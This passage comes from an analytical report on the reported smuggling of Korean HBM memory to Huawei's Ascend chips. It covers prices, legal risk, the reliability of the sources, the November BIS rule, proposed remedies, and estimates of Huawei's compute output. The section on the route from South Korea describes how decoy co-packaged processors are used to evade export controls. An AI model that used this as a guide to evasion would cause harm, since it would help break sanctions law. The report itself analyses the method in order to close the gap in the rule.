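About one chip in seven would have at least one bad stack. Because stacks are hard to remove, the customer can also lose the seven good ones, worth $28,000 at the reported price, and the logic dies. Huawei might save some of these chips by switching off the bad stack and selling them with less memory. Huawei and the customer could still disagree about whether the stack arrived faulty or the plant damaged it, and a customer who bought smuggled memory would have trouble taking the dispute to court.

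#### Legal risk

A customer that supplied memory to Huawei would also risk breaking US law. It could break the 2020 rule just by delivering HBM to Huawei's packaging plant, even inside China. US export law also forbids anyone to buy, store or use controlled goods that they know were exported illegally. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using Ascend chips might already be violating that prohibition. A customer that had itself bought the smuggled memory would find it much harder to claim it did not know.

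The United States cannot easily prosecute a company in China, but it can add the company to the Entity List. Huawei is already on that list and has little left to lose, while an internet company that uses American chips and software in its data centres abroad could lose a lot. This difference may be partly why Huawei made the request, which moves the riskiest purchase to someone else. Huawei may equally have wanted to save cash, or to give its scarce logic dies first to customers who could use them immediately. The reporting does not establish its motive.

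### What the memory costs

The price in the report comes from a chip broker in Shenzhen. The broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E had sold in China for several hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. An AI chip usually has six to eight stacks, so the memory for one chip costs:

6 × $4,000 = $24,000

8 × $4,000 = $32,000

Both Korean summaries and Hüber's *HBM-Schmuggel nach China* give this range. It covers only the memory, and the customer still has to pay for the rest of the chip, the server and the electricity.

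Hüber also points out that the report does not give the capacity of a $4,000 stack. HBM3E stacks commonly hold 24 or 36 GB, so the price is about $167 or $111 per gigabyte. The 960DT probably needs 36 GB stacks, which would cost $6,000 each if $4,000 buys only 24 GB and the price rises in proportion to capacity. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its first row uses $500 to illustrate "several hundred dollars", and its third row uses Epoch AI's assumption that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging.

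| Assumption | Six stacks | Eight stacks |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per stack, late 2025 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| $4,000 per stack, November 2026 | $24,000 | $32,000 |
| $4,000 per stack, with a fifth lost in packaging | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| $6,000 per stack, if $4,000 buys only 24 GB | $36,000 | $48,000 |

The 2025 price that the broker remembers is believable because it is close to Epoch AI's assumption of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled memory, at which a 24 GB stack would cost $360 and a 36 GB stack $540. That assumption is seven to eleven times too low for November 2026.

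Eight stacks at $4,000 each would cost $32,000. That is 86% of the price of a complete Ascend 950DT in September, and 80% of Epoch AI's estimate for a complete Nvidia B300, which also has 288 GB of HBM3E. Huawei's largest Ascend 960 system has 4,096 chips, so a customer would need 32,768 stacks, which would cost about $131 million before any losses.

A buyer in China might still find this worthwhile. A 960DT has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a 950DT, so it would offer the same bandwidth per dollar at 2.4 times the 950DT's September price, or about $89,000. At that price, a customer who spent $32,000 on memory could pay Huawei $57,000 for everything else. To match the B300, the whole chip could cost no more than $48,000, which would leave $16,000 for Huawei's part. Huawei has not published a price for the 960DT, with or without memory.

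### The route from South Korea

The smuggling method relies on the exemption for co-packaged chips, as does the method SemiAnalysis described in its allegations against Faraday. One of the smugglers who spoke to The Information owns a chip design company, which gives him a reason to order HBM, though its processors are too weak for any data centre to want. He is in his 40s, speaks Chinese and Korean and used to work in the South Korean chip industry, according to a Wccftech report relayed by TechRadar.

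Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia combine the memory with the weak processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers and commuters carry them over the border into mainland China in luggage and cars. Workshops there remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks warp or crack during removal.

Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole* asks in its subheading, "Is it smuggling if it's technically legal?" It is doubtful that the shipments are legal, given the exemption's condition about the package's dominant function. It is also odd that couriers hide the goods in suitcases for the last part of the journey. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, so under US law the goods have already reached China by then, and hiding them does nothing to satisfy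 the US rules. The summaries do not explain why the couriers do this. They may be avoiding mainland customs and import tax, or a paper trail that leads to the buyer. People who were confident that their business was legal would presumably use a freight company.

The smugglers tolerate so much breakage because the price is high. Suppose a company that can buy HBM3E legally pays $600 for a stack. If half the smuggled stacks break, each surviving one has cost $1,200, plus the processor, packaging and transport, and it sells for about $4,000. If smugglers were bringing in nearly as much HBM as Chinese buyers wanted, competition would push the price down towards their costs. The $4,000 price therefore suggests that they are bringing in much less.

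According to 서, the broker, who is in their twenties and sells mostly to Huawei's customers, rejects the word "smuggler" and told The Information that the work was a contribution to the motherland. One smuggler who orders memory in South Korea, apparently the owner of the chip design company, wants to leave the trade. He said that several competitors were now using his route, and that the authorities would find it more easily as more people joined. He expects South Korea and the United States to enforce their rules more strictly, and plans to sell most of his stake in the company in 2027.

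### How reliable the report is

The claims spread quickly in early November, but nearly all the coverage is based on the one article. Hüber, Tom's Hardware and TechRadar wrote about it on 3 November, and a Chinese technology commentator, AB Kuai.Dong, summarised it for a much wider audience on X. 서 and 한 give the same facts in almost the same order, so they may have worked from the same news agency text. These outlets added legal and technical background, but no new witnesses. Stan wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

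TechRadar criticised the article for relying heavily on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The criticism is fair, especially of the price. Every outlet that prints the $4,000 figure is repeating one broker, who benefits if buyers believe it is the going rate. The claims about Huawei are somewhat better supported, because The Information also spoke to Huawei customers and people who know its supply chain. Such sources are normally anonymous, because a customer who spoke openly would risk losing its chip supply and facing US sanctions.

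The Information's September report on CXMT's HBM3E was also consistent with what Reuters heard from its own sources in October. This does not confirm the November article, but it shows that the outlet has had good information about Chinese memory.

#### Independent evidence

Several parts of the story have some independent support. Anonymous sources told Reuters about the same expensive grey market two months before the broker described it, and SemiAnalysis described the packaging method in April 2025. TechInsights also found Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, but this is weaker support because much or all of that memory probably came from the stockpile.

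The closest support for the claim about Huawei's customers comes from Bloomberg. The Straits Times reported in September that Huawei cited tight component supply when it told customers about the 60% price rise for the 950DT. Since Huawei was already discussing shortages with customers, asking them to help find the scarcest component would be a natural next step, but Bloomberg did not report that Huawei had done so.

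The price of the 950DT is roughly consistent with the broker's figure. Memory costs alone would explain the chip's price rise over the summer if each of four stacks had become about $3,500 more expensive, which is close to the increase implied by the broker's two prices. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the broker was describing a whole year rather than three months, and Epoch AI expects only a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 to contain smuggled memory.

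Hüber mentions recent pictures of Chinese workshops taking apart Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards to reuse the processor and memory in AI hardware. The pictures are weak evidence that workshops can remove HBM. TechRadar links to a report that they may be AI-generated. Even if they are real, they show only that such workshops exist and have some of the skills needed, because the memory on a graphics card sits on an ordinary circuit board and is much easier to remove than HBM.

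#### What remains hard to explain

It is unclear from the summaries how a small company with unsellable processors can order HBM3E at all during such a shortage, and this is the largest gap in the story. The smuggler might buy from a distributor, pay far more than the contract price or take stacks that bigger customers rejected. He might also have real access, but only for small orders.

Small orders would not be enough for the 960DT. At eight stacks per chip, Huawei would need 800,000 stacks to make 100,000 chips, plus replacements for any that break. That is slightly more than Faraday's extra revenue could have paid for in the first half of 2025, even on generous assumptions. At $4,000 each, the stacks would cost $3.2 billion. Smugglers could perhaps reach that volume through many companies like the one in the report, but nobody has shown that they have. Huawei may have told customers that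 the 960DT would run largely on Korean memory without any assurance that they could find enough of it.

Once the 960DT is on sale, a teardown could test the first claim fairly well. The stockpile can explain the HBM2E in the 910C, but HBM3E would be much harder to explain that way, especially if die markings showed that Samsung or SK Hynix had made it in 2025 or 2026. A teardown couldn't distinguish a stack that Huawei bought from one that a customer supplied, so evidence of the request itself would have to come from a contract, a court case or a customer willing to speak openly.

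## Responses since the report, and ways to close the gap in the rule

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said this included both South Korean and US controls, according to 서. These replies do not contradict the article, which did not accuse either company of selling to Huawei.

### The TSMC precedent

A supplier can face investigation and export restrictions even if it didn't knowingly sell to Huawei. According to 서, US officials investigated TSMC in 2024 after its chips turned up in Huawei products, and later ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. Sophgo had ordered those dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (2026). The Information suggested that Samsung and SK Hynix could face similar scrutiny if their memory appears in Chinese AI chips.

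The memory makers have a better excuse than TSMC did. TSMC made dies to a customer's design, which it could have compared with Huawei's, whereas an HBM stack is a standard product that is the same for every buyer. But a memory maker can still ask why a small company with no successful processor wants the newest HBM during a shortage. Press reports have now described the smuggling method twice, so it will be harder for memory makers to say they didn't know about it next time.

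An order like TSMC's would cost the two companies little, since they already cannot sell HBM to China without a licence. Both have more to lose at their large memory factories in China, which need US permission to bring in American equipment. That gives Washington another way to pressure them.

On 11 November, The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* (2026) reported that both companies could face tighter export checks, with higher costs and slower shipments. The reason was US scrutiny of Nvidia's shipments to China, not smuggled HBM.

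### The BIS rule of 19 November

BIS issued a large new rule 17 days after The Information's article, but not in response to it. The law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop restricted companies from using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. BIS did not mention HBM in the release.

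Renting computing power had been outside the controls because BIS had held since 2009 that it was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

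The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the data-centre control explicitly excludes HBM, which makes sense because nobody rents memory stacks on their own. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes any change to the exclusion for co-packaged chips. The gap that the smugglers use therefore seems unchanged since 2024.

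Another provision requires a licence to send advanced semiconductors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. This could matter for HBM because smugglers reportedly use packaging companies in South-East Asia. BIS's summary doesn't make clear whether "advanced semiconductors" includes separate memory stacks. If the term doesn't include them, a distributor can send stacks to a packaging plant in Malaysia as before.

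### How the rule could still affect smugglers

The rule's provisions on logic dies may do more against smuggling. BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) after the Sophgo affair. By default, it treats a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or finer process as an advanced AI chip that needs a licence, until someone shows otherwise.

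According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, there were three ways to do that. The designer could have US approval, the chipmaker could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Under the new rule, designers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Russia and similar countries, or in the five countries above, can use only the first way.

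Sources disagree on whether the presumption was in force before November. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the presumption. Morrison Foerster says the May announcement was about a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in April 2026 BIS (2026) was still explaining how companies could overcome the presumption. The announcement at least caused confusion, as John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, complained in a letter that August.

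A decoy processor would have easily passed the old transistor test. Nvidia's V100, made on a 12-nanometre process, had about 21 billion transistors on one of the largest dies made up to that time. The cheap 16-nanometre die in the packages that SemiAnalysis described would have had far fewer. A Chinese-owned designer can no longer use that test to clear such a die.

But a smuggler can easily get around this. A designer in South Korea or Taiwan with no Chinese parent can still use all three routes. The presumption also does not apply to older processes such as 28 nanometres, which are good enough for a processor that a workshop will throw away.

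TSMC seems to have gone further than the rule requires. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that it will generally limit the affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Staff must also check each customer's owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including on orders through intermediaries in Taiwan and elsewhere. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new regulations. If the sources are right, TSMC would refuse a Chinese designer's decoy even at 28 nanometres, but the smuggler could take the order to another chipmaker.

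The rule could also change how much HBM Chinese companies want to smuggle. Those that lose access to Nvidia chips abroad may order more Ascend chips, which need HBM. On the other hand, one of Reuters' sources said some Chinese designers were still getting 7-nanometre dies from TSMC before 19 November. Without those dies, the designers would need less HBM, leaving more for Huawei's customers.

### Other reactions

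Beijing called the new controls "economic coercion", according to an Associated Press report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and The Straits Times reported that China had threatened to retaliate. Both reactions were to the BIS rule, not to the reports about Huawei and smuggled memory. In November, South Korea's government reportedly said that existing deliveries of Nvidia chips should continue, but that was not about the Huawei reports either.

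South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong could each interrupt the smuggling route, which can pass through all three. Hong Kong is the least likely to act, because its government has long said that it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries.

BIS now threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. But the threat concerns evasion of the November rule, so it does not clearly extend to HBM.

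A group of US senators wrote to the Commerce Department on 12 November asking it to deal with smuggling and other gaps. On 20 November, President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, without giving details.

### Two packages to test the remedies on

Any remedy has to stop decoys without blocking ordinary products. Some network equipment, for example, uses HBM to hold data waiting to be sent, and its processors can be slow by AI standards. The table compares a hypothetical chip of this kind with a hypothetical decoy. The memory prices are $15 per gigabyte for the network processor and $600 per stack for the decoy.

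| | Network processor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 100 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 800 | 80 |
| Memory | 2 stacks of HBM2E, 16 GB each | 8 stacks of HBM3E, 24 GB each |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Cost of the memory | $480 | $4,800 |
| Value of the whole package | $3,000 | $4,850 |
| Memory's share of the value | 16% | 99% |

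Both chips score below 1,600, so an exporter who considers only processing performance can send either to China without a licence.

### Enforcing the existing test

BIS could start by enforcing the condition that processing must be the package's dominant function. The network processor meets this condition, but the decoy does not. Enforcing it needs no new regulation, and BIS could apply it to both past and future shipments.

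This is hard to prove in court because the 2024 rule gives no measure of dominance. BIS could publish one. Share of value clearly separates the two examples, but prices are easy to manipulate, especially when the smuggler owns the company that designs the processor.

Bandwidth per operation would be harder to fake:

bandwidth per operation = memory bandwidth ÷ operations per second

The network processor has about 0.009 bytes of bandwidth per operation, and the decoy has 1 byte, over 100 times as much. A smuggler could respond by using a better processor and fewer stacks. Pairing two HBM3E stacks with a processor that runs 200 trillion operations per second, the most allowed without triggering the processing controls, would lower the ratio to about 0.0125, close to the network processor's. The smuggler would then need a much faster processor for every two stacks, instead of a nearly worthless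 one for every eight. That would raise the cost without ending the trade, and $4,000 per stack leaves a lot of room for extra expense.

### Adding a memory limit

A fixed limit on memory would be easier to apply. If BIS required a licence for any co-packaged chip with more than 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the decoy would need a licence but the network processor would not. A single HBM3E stack supplies about 1.25 TB/s, so even a decoy with one stack would exceed the limit. Smugglers could then no longer use the exemption to obtain the memory that the Ascend 960DT probably needs.

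The US government has controlled chips by their memory before. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had begun to require licences for its H20 and for other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth. The H20 has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, and a decoy with three HBM3E stacks would stay under that. Smugglers would need about 267,000 of these packages to supply 100,000 Ascend 960DTs, compared with 100,000 packages if each held eight stacks. A limit high enough to spare most commercial chips would therefore make smuggling less efficient but would not stop it.

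A low limit would catch more legitimate products, and their number would grow as memory makers retire HBM2E and designers of modest chips have to move to newer stacks. A single HBM4 stack already exceeds 2 TB/s. The limit would also have to apply to the bandwidth the stacks can deliver on their own. If BIS measured the bandwidth the processor uses, a smuggler could connect only a few of each stack's data lines and declare a low figure.

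### Warning packaging companies

AI Frontiers has urged BIS to issue red-flag guidance, as TechRadar noted. Such guidance lists the signs that should make a company ask questions before filling an order. It suits packaging companies because they handle both the memory and the processor, while the memory maker sees only an order for stacks.

The decoy would look suspicious for several reasons. It combines the most expensive memory with a processor that could never use it, and its designer probably has no software, published specifications or known buyers. If SemiAnalysis was right about the earlier packages, the customer might also ask for weak solder, which would be hard to disguise because the stacks have to come off again. The network processor might raise a question about where it is going, but its designer could provide a data sheet and a list of buyers.

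BIS could publish guidance quickly, with little burden on honest companies. A packaging company knowingly taking part in the scheme would learn nothing from the guidance, because it already knows what it is making. But it would find it harder to claim later that it had noticed nothing unusual.

### Checking customers

US lawmakers have mostly asked for stricter checks on who orders chips. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to stop foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from ordering custom AI chips from contract chipmakers (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026)). In his August letter, Moolenaar demanded that BIS enforce existing checks. Both letters were about logic dies, and the November rule includes much of what the lawmakers asked for. BIS could require similar checks from HBM makers and their distributors.

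Checks on ownership alone might miss the decoy, since its designer could be a South Korean company with a South Korean owner. It would be better to track the product. The licence exception for HBM already requires exporters to count the stacks that return from some Chinese packaging plants, and a memory maker could similarly ask small customers to show who bought the finished processors. The decoy's designer would have to invent customers, while the network company could identify its buyers, though some of them might object.

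Sellers would currently lose almost no business by questioning their customers, although lost business is the usual objection to doing so. SK Hynix has more than twice as many orders as it can fill and could sell a suspicious customer's stacks to someone else the same day. Honest small designers would have more to fear, since a memory maker with that many orders may find it easier to refuse them than to check them.

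Red-flag guidance and a published measure of the dominant function look like the best place to start, because neither would burden the network processor much. A low memory limit would work better against HBM3E, and BIS could add one if the trade continued.

### The wider dispute over export controls

Supporters of tighter controls argue that a rule that is easy to get around protects very little. Moolenaar, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), called the November rule an important step in protecting America's lead in AI. The senators who wrote on 12 November cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind. Supporters can say that any delay is valuable when the lead is so narrow, though critics could take the same estimate as a sign that four years of chip controls have not achieved much.

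Another common objection is that controls push China to make its own chips sooner. This is more convincing against the original HBM ban than against closing the gap in it. CXMT already has eager customers and the incentive of a $4,000 black-market price, but low yield and limited capacity hold it back. Cutting off smuggled memory would not solve either problem in 2027. Over a longer period, the cutoff might help CXMT, because designers who had given up on Korean memory would have more reason to build their chips around CXMT's memory and help the company find its faults.

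The burden on lawful trade is easier to see. Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the November rule also threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC also paused some shipments to non-Chinese designers, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Faisal (2026) in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*. ETNews warned that South Korean companies, which make up six of the 24 packaging companies on the US approved list, could lose work from designers in the newly restricted countries. A measure aimed only at packages with HBM would disrupt far less trade, because phones and cars rarely use HBM.

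The US has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences covering certain chips bound for China. By November, US records showed approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to an EconoTimes headline. If each chip has six stacks of HBM, those chips would contain about 5.3 million stacks, over six times what Huawei would need for 100,000 Ascend 960DTs.

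Approval doesn't guarantee that the chips will be delivered, but the approvals make it harder to justify strict HBM controls simply as a way to keep fast memory out of China. The stronger justification is that memory inside an American chip doesn't help Huawei build a rival product, and that a Chinese company using American chips still depends on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Anyone who thinks China should have neither American nor Huawei chips will want BIS to close the gap and stop granting the licences.

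## How much computing power the memory shortage costs Huawei

Closing the gap in the HBM rule matters most if memory is what limits Huawei's chip output. The most detailed public attempt to measure this is a model by Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips Huawei's memory can supply and converts them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

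### From wafers to chips

The calculation for Chinese memory starts with the wafers that CXMT sets aside for HBM. Epoch AI uses forecasts from SemiAnalysis. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) forecasts nearly 30,000 of these wafers a month at the end of 2026, or about 360,000 over a full year at that rate. But CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and the wafers then take months to become finished chips. Epoch AI corrects for both delays by cutting the 2026 output to a quarter, or about 90,000 wafers.

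The table shows the remaining steps, using a round figure of 500 dies per wafer. The yields are those Wang and colleagues assume for eight-layer HBM3, which are 35% for making the dies and 70% for stacking them, or about 25% overall. The other assumptions are Epoch AI's.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| CXMT wafers that reach finished chips in 2026 | 90,000 |
| Working eight-layer stacks, at a 25% yield | 1.4 million |
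| Huawei's share, at 75% | 1.05 million |
| Stacks from XMC, which makes a tenth as many and sells them all to Huawei | 0.14 million |
| Ascend 950DTs, at four stacks each | 300,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs after losing a fifth in packaging | 240,000 |

Epoch AI also estimates 240,000. Its inputs for dies and yield may differ from these, so the exact match is partly luck. If memory yield were perfect, the same wafers would supply nearly a million chips.

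Later news suggests that even 240,000 is optimistic for 2026. CXMT would have had to start the wafers by July, but it seems to have begun volume production of HBM3E only in November. HBM3 was an alternative, but Wang and colleagues wrote in June that CXMT was still struggling to supply it steadily. Standard HBM3 is also a little too slow for the bandwidth Huawei advertises. Some of these chips have probably slipped into 2027.

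### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

Most of Huawei's 2026 output doesn't depend on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, half of them 950PRs, which probably contain no HBM.

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C has no native support for the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. Another Epoch AI analysis, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), rates the 910C at 0.76.

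The last column of the table repeats the conversion with memory bandwidth, of which an H100 has 3.35 TB/s.

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents (arithmetic) | H100-equivalents (bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, no HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 95,000 |
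| Total | 1.5 million | 870,000 | 1.15 million |

The sum differs from Epoch AI's 880,000 only because of rounding. If none of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM arrived before the end of the year, the total would fall by 120,000, and Huawei's output would be a little over 3% of Nvidia's.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million H100-equivalents of bandwidth for Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei would have between 5% and 6% of that. Bandwidth is the fairer measure for decode, and arithmetic is fairer for prefill and training.

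The mix is less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative. It takes the unusual revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, assumes that all of it came from smuggled memory, and divides by $15 per GB. Its total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, but a sales target is weak evidence of actual output.

Two of Epoch AI's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The stockpile calculation assumes that Huawei had made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, while Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 by the end of March 2026. For both to be right, Huawei would have had to sell nearly 300,000 in three months, or about two thirds of the 430,000 expected for the whole year. That is possible if it used up the old memory early, but one of the estimates may be wrong.

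Satellite images offer a partial check. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated from the cooling equipment that its four AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They put the computing power already running there at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They couldn't count the chips from the images, and they used Epoch AI's sales estimates to work out which chips were in the buildings. Their estimate is therefore evidence that Huawei has room for many chips, but it doesn't confirm how many Huawei made.

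### What unlimited memory would be worth

The cost of the shortage depends on how many chips Huawei could make if it had all the memory it wanted. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the number for 2026 would be more than 5 million 910Cs, if Huawei could pair every logic die that China's advanced factories could make with HBM. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each:

5 million × 0.76 = 3.8 million

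That would be about 17% of Nvidia's output instead of 4%. By this estimate, the shortage cuts Huawei's annual output by 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or three quarters of what it could otherwise produce.

The shortage probably reduces Huawei's computing power by less than this, partly because Huawei may not have enough logic dies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C it replaces, and takes this as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI similarly thinks this was probably because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If SMIC could make dies for only 3 million Ascend 950s, for example, unlimited memory would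 raise Huawei's output to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the shortage would be reducing output by about 600,000.

The global shortage would also have limited Huawei. Five million 910Cs need 640 million GB of HBM, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips need about 1.7 billion GB, assuming 288 GB each. If Nvidia takes 52% of the world's supply, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about a fifth of all the HBM made in 2026, when SK Hynix had already sold its entire output. Without the US ban, Huawei could have bid for that memory, but it probably could not have bought all it needed.

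### Why chip performance matters more by 2028

Epoch AI also projects what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, which is a better guide to the years after the stockpile runs out. In 2026, Huawei could make only the 240,000 950DTs this way, and Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The confidence intervals are wide, but Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's throughout them.

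The lead has two parts:

Nvidia's lead = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in computing power per GB of HBM

The next table splits it up for both measures of output.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total arithmetic | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

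If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2026, it could produce more than a third as much computing power as Nvidia. In 2028, matching Nvidia's HBM would let it produce only a ninth as much. More memory therefore helps Huawei less over time, though it still doesn't have enough.

Nvidia gains because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC, a ratio Epoch AI expects to last until 2030. Nvidia will also put more silicon in each package. In 2028 it should mostly be selling the Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to do nine to eighteen times as many 4-bit operations as the Ascend 960. The Rubin Ultra's memory capacity is still unclear. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but Nvidia is reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB, which would let it make a third more chips from the same amount of HBM.

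Huawei plans to respond by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030, in which China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. One published estimate is only 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million. Epoch AI also had to guess the chip's specifications, because Huawei hasn't published them.

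Huawei has sped up its roadmap since Epoch AI built the model. It brought the 960DT forward and plans to launch a sister chip, the 960PR, in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) accounted for the faster schedule and still expected Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

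Releasing the 960DT earlier wouldn't give Huawei more computing power from its scarce memory, either. Each 960DT uses 288 GB of HBM, as much as three 950DTs, but has the computing power of only two. The three 950DTs also have more total memory bandwidth, 12 TB/s compared with 9.6 TB/s. Customers may prefer the 960DT because it is easier to run a large model on fewer, faster chips, but Huawei would produce more total computing power from the same memory if it kept making the 950DT.

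### Ten times as much smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible.

The smuggling scenario is even less plausible than it sounds. The smuggled memory would give Huawei a total of eleven times as much HBM as Chinese factories alone would supply, and as much usable HBM as Nvidia has in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 44% of the world's HBM that year, so smugglers would have to divert roughly 40% of the world's supply. In this scenario Huawei has no memory shortage compared with Nvidia, and the 11% is what its weaker chips could do with that memory.

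Epoch AI puts the cost at more than $40 billion, which implies about 2.7 billion GB of memory at its assumed price of $15 per GB, which it calls very conservative. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 per stack, or $111 to $167 per GB, the same memory would cost roughly $300 billion to $440 billion. Even the low end is 25 times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026, and close to a year of SK Hynix's total revenue at its third-quarter pace.

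The larger bill makes the scenario look even more far-fetched, but it is not a forecast of what smuggling would cost in 2028. The $4,000 price comes from one broker in a very tight market. Smugglers trying to buy 40% of the world's HBM would push the price up, while new factories in Korea or better yields at CXMT could bring it down. The 11% doesn't depend on price, since Epoch AI starts from an assumed quantity of memory.

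Smuggling on a smaller scale is easier to imagine. If Huawei smuggled in only as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would double to about 2% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's price and $30 billion to $44 billion at the broker's. Several large internet companies could conceivably split even the higher bill, which is roughly what happens when Huawei asks customers to supply the memory.

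The broker's $4,000 price is not a reason to lower Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 smuggled-memory 950DTs in 2026, because that estimate starts from what distributors earned outside China. The broker's price is what a buyer pays in Shenzhen, after everyone along the route has taken a cut and many stacks have broken.

For China as a whole, smuggling finished chips has brought in far more computing power than smuggling memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of finished chips by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The smuggled memory in the 2026 mix adds only 40,000. Finished chips also provide more computing power per gigabyte of HBM. An Nvidia B300 has 288 GB and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, while the same amount of memory in an Ascend 960DT supports only about one.

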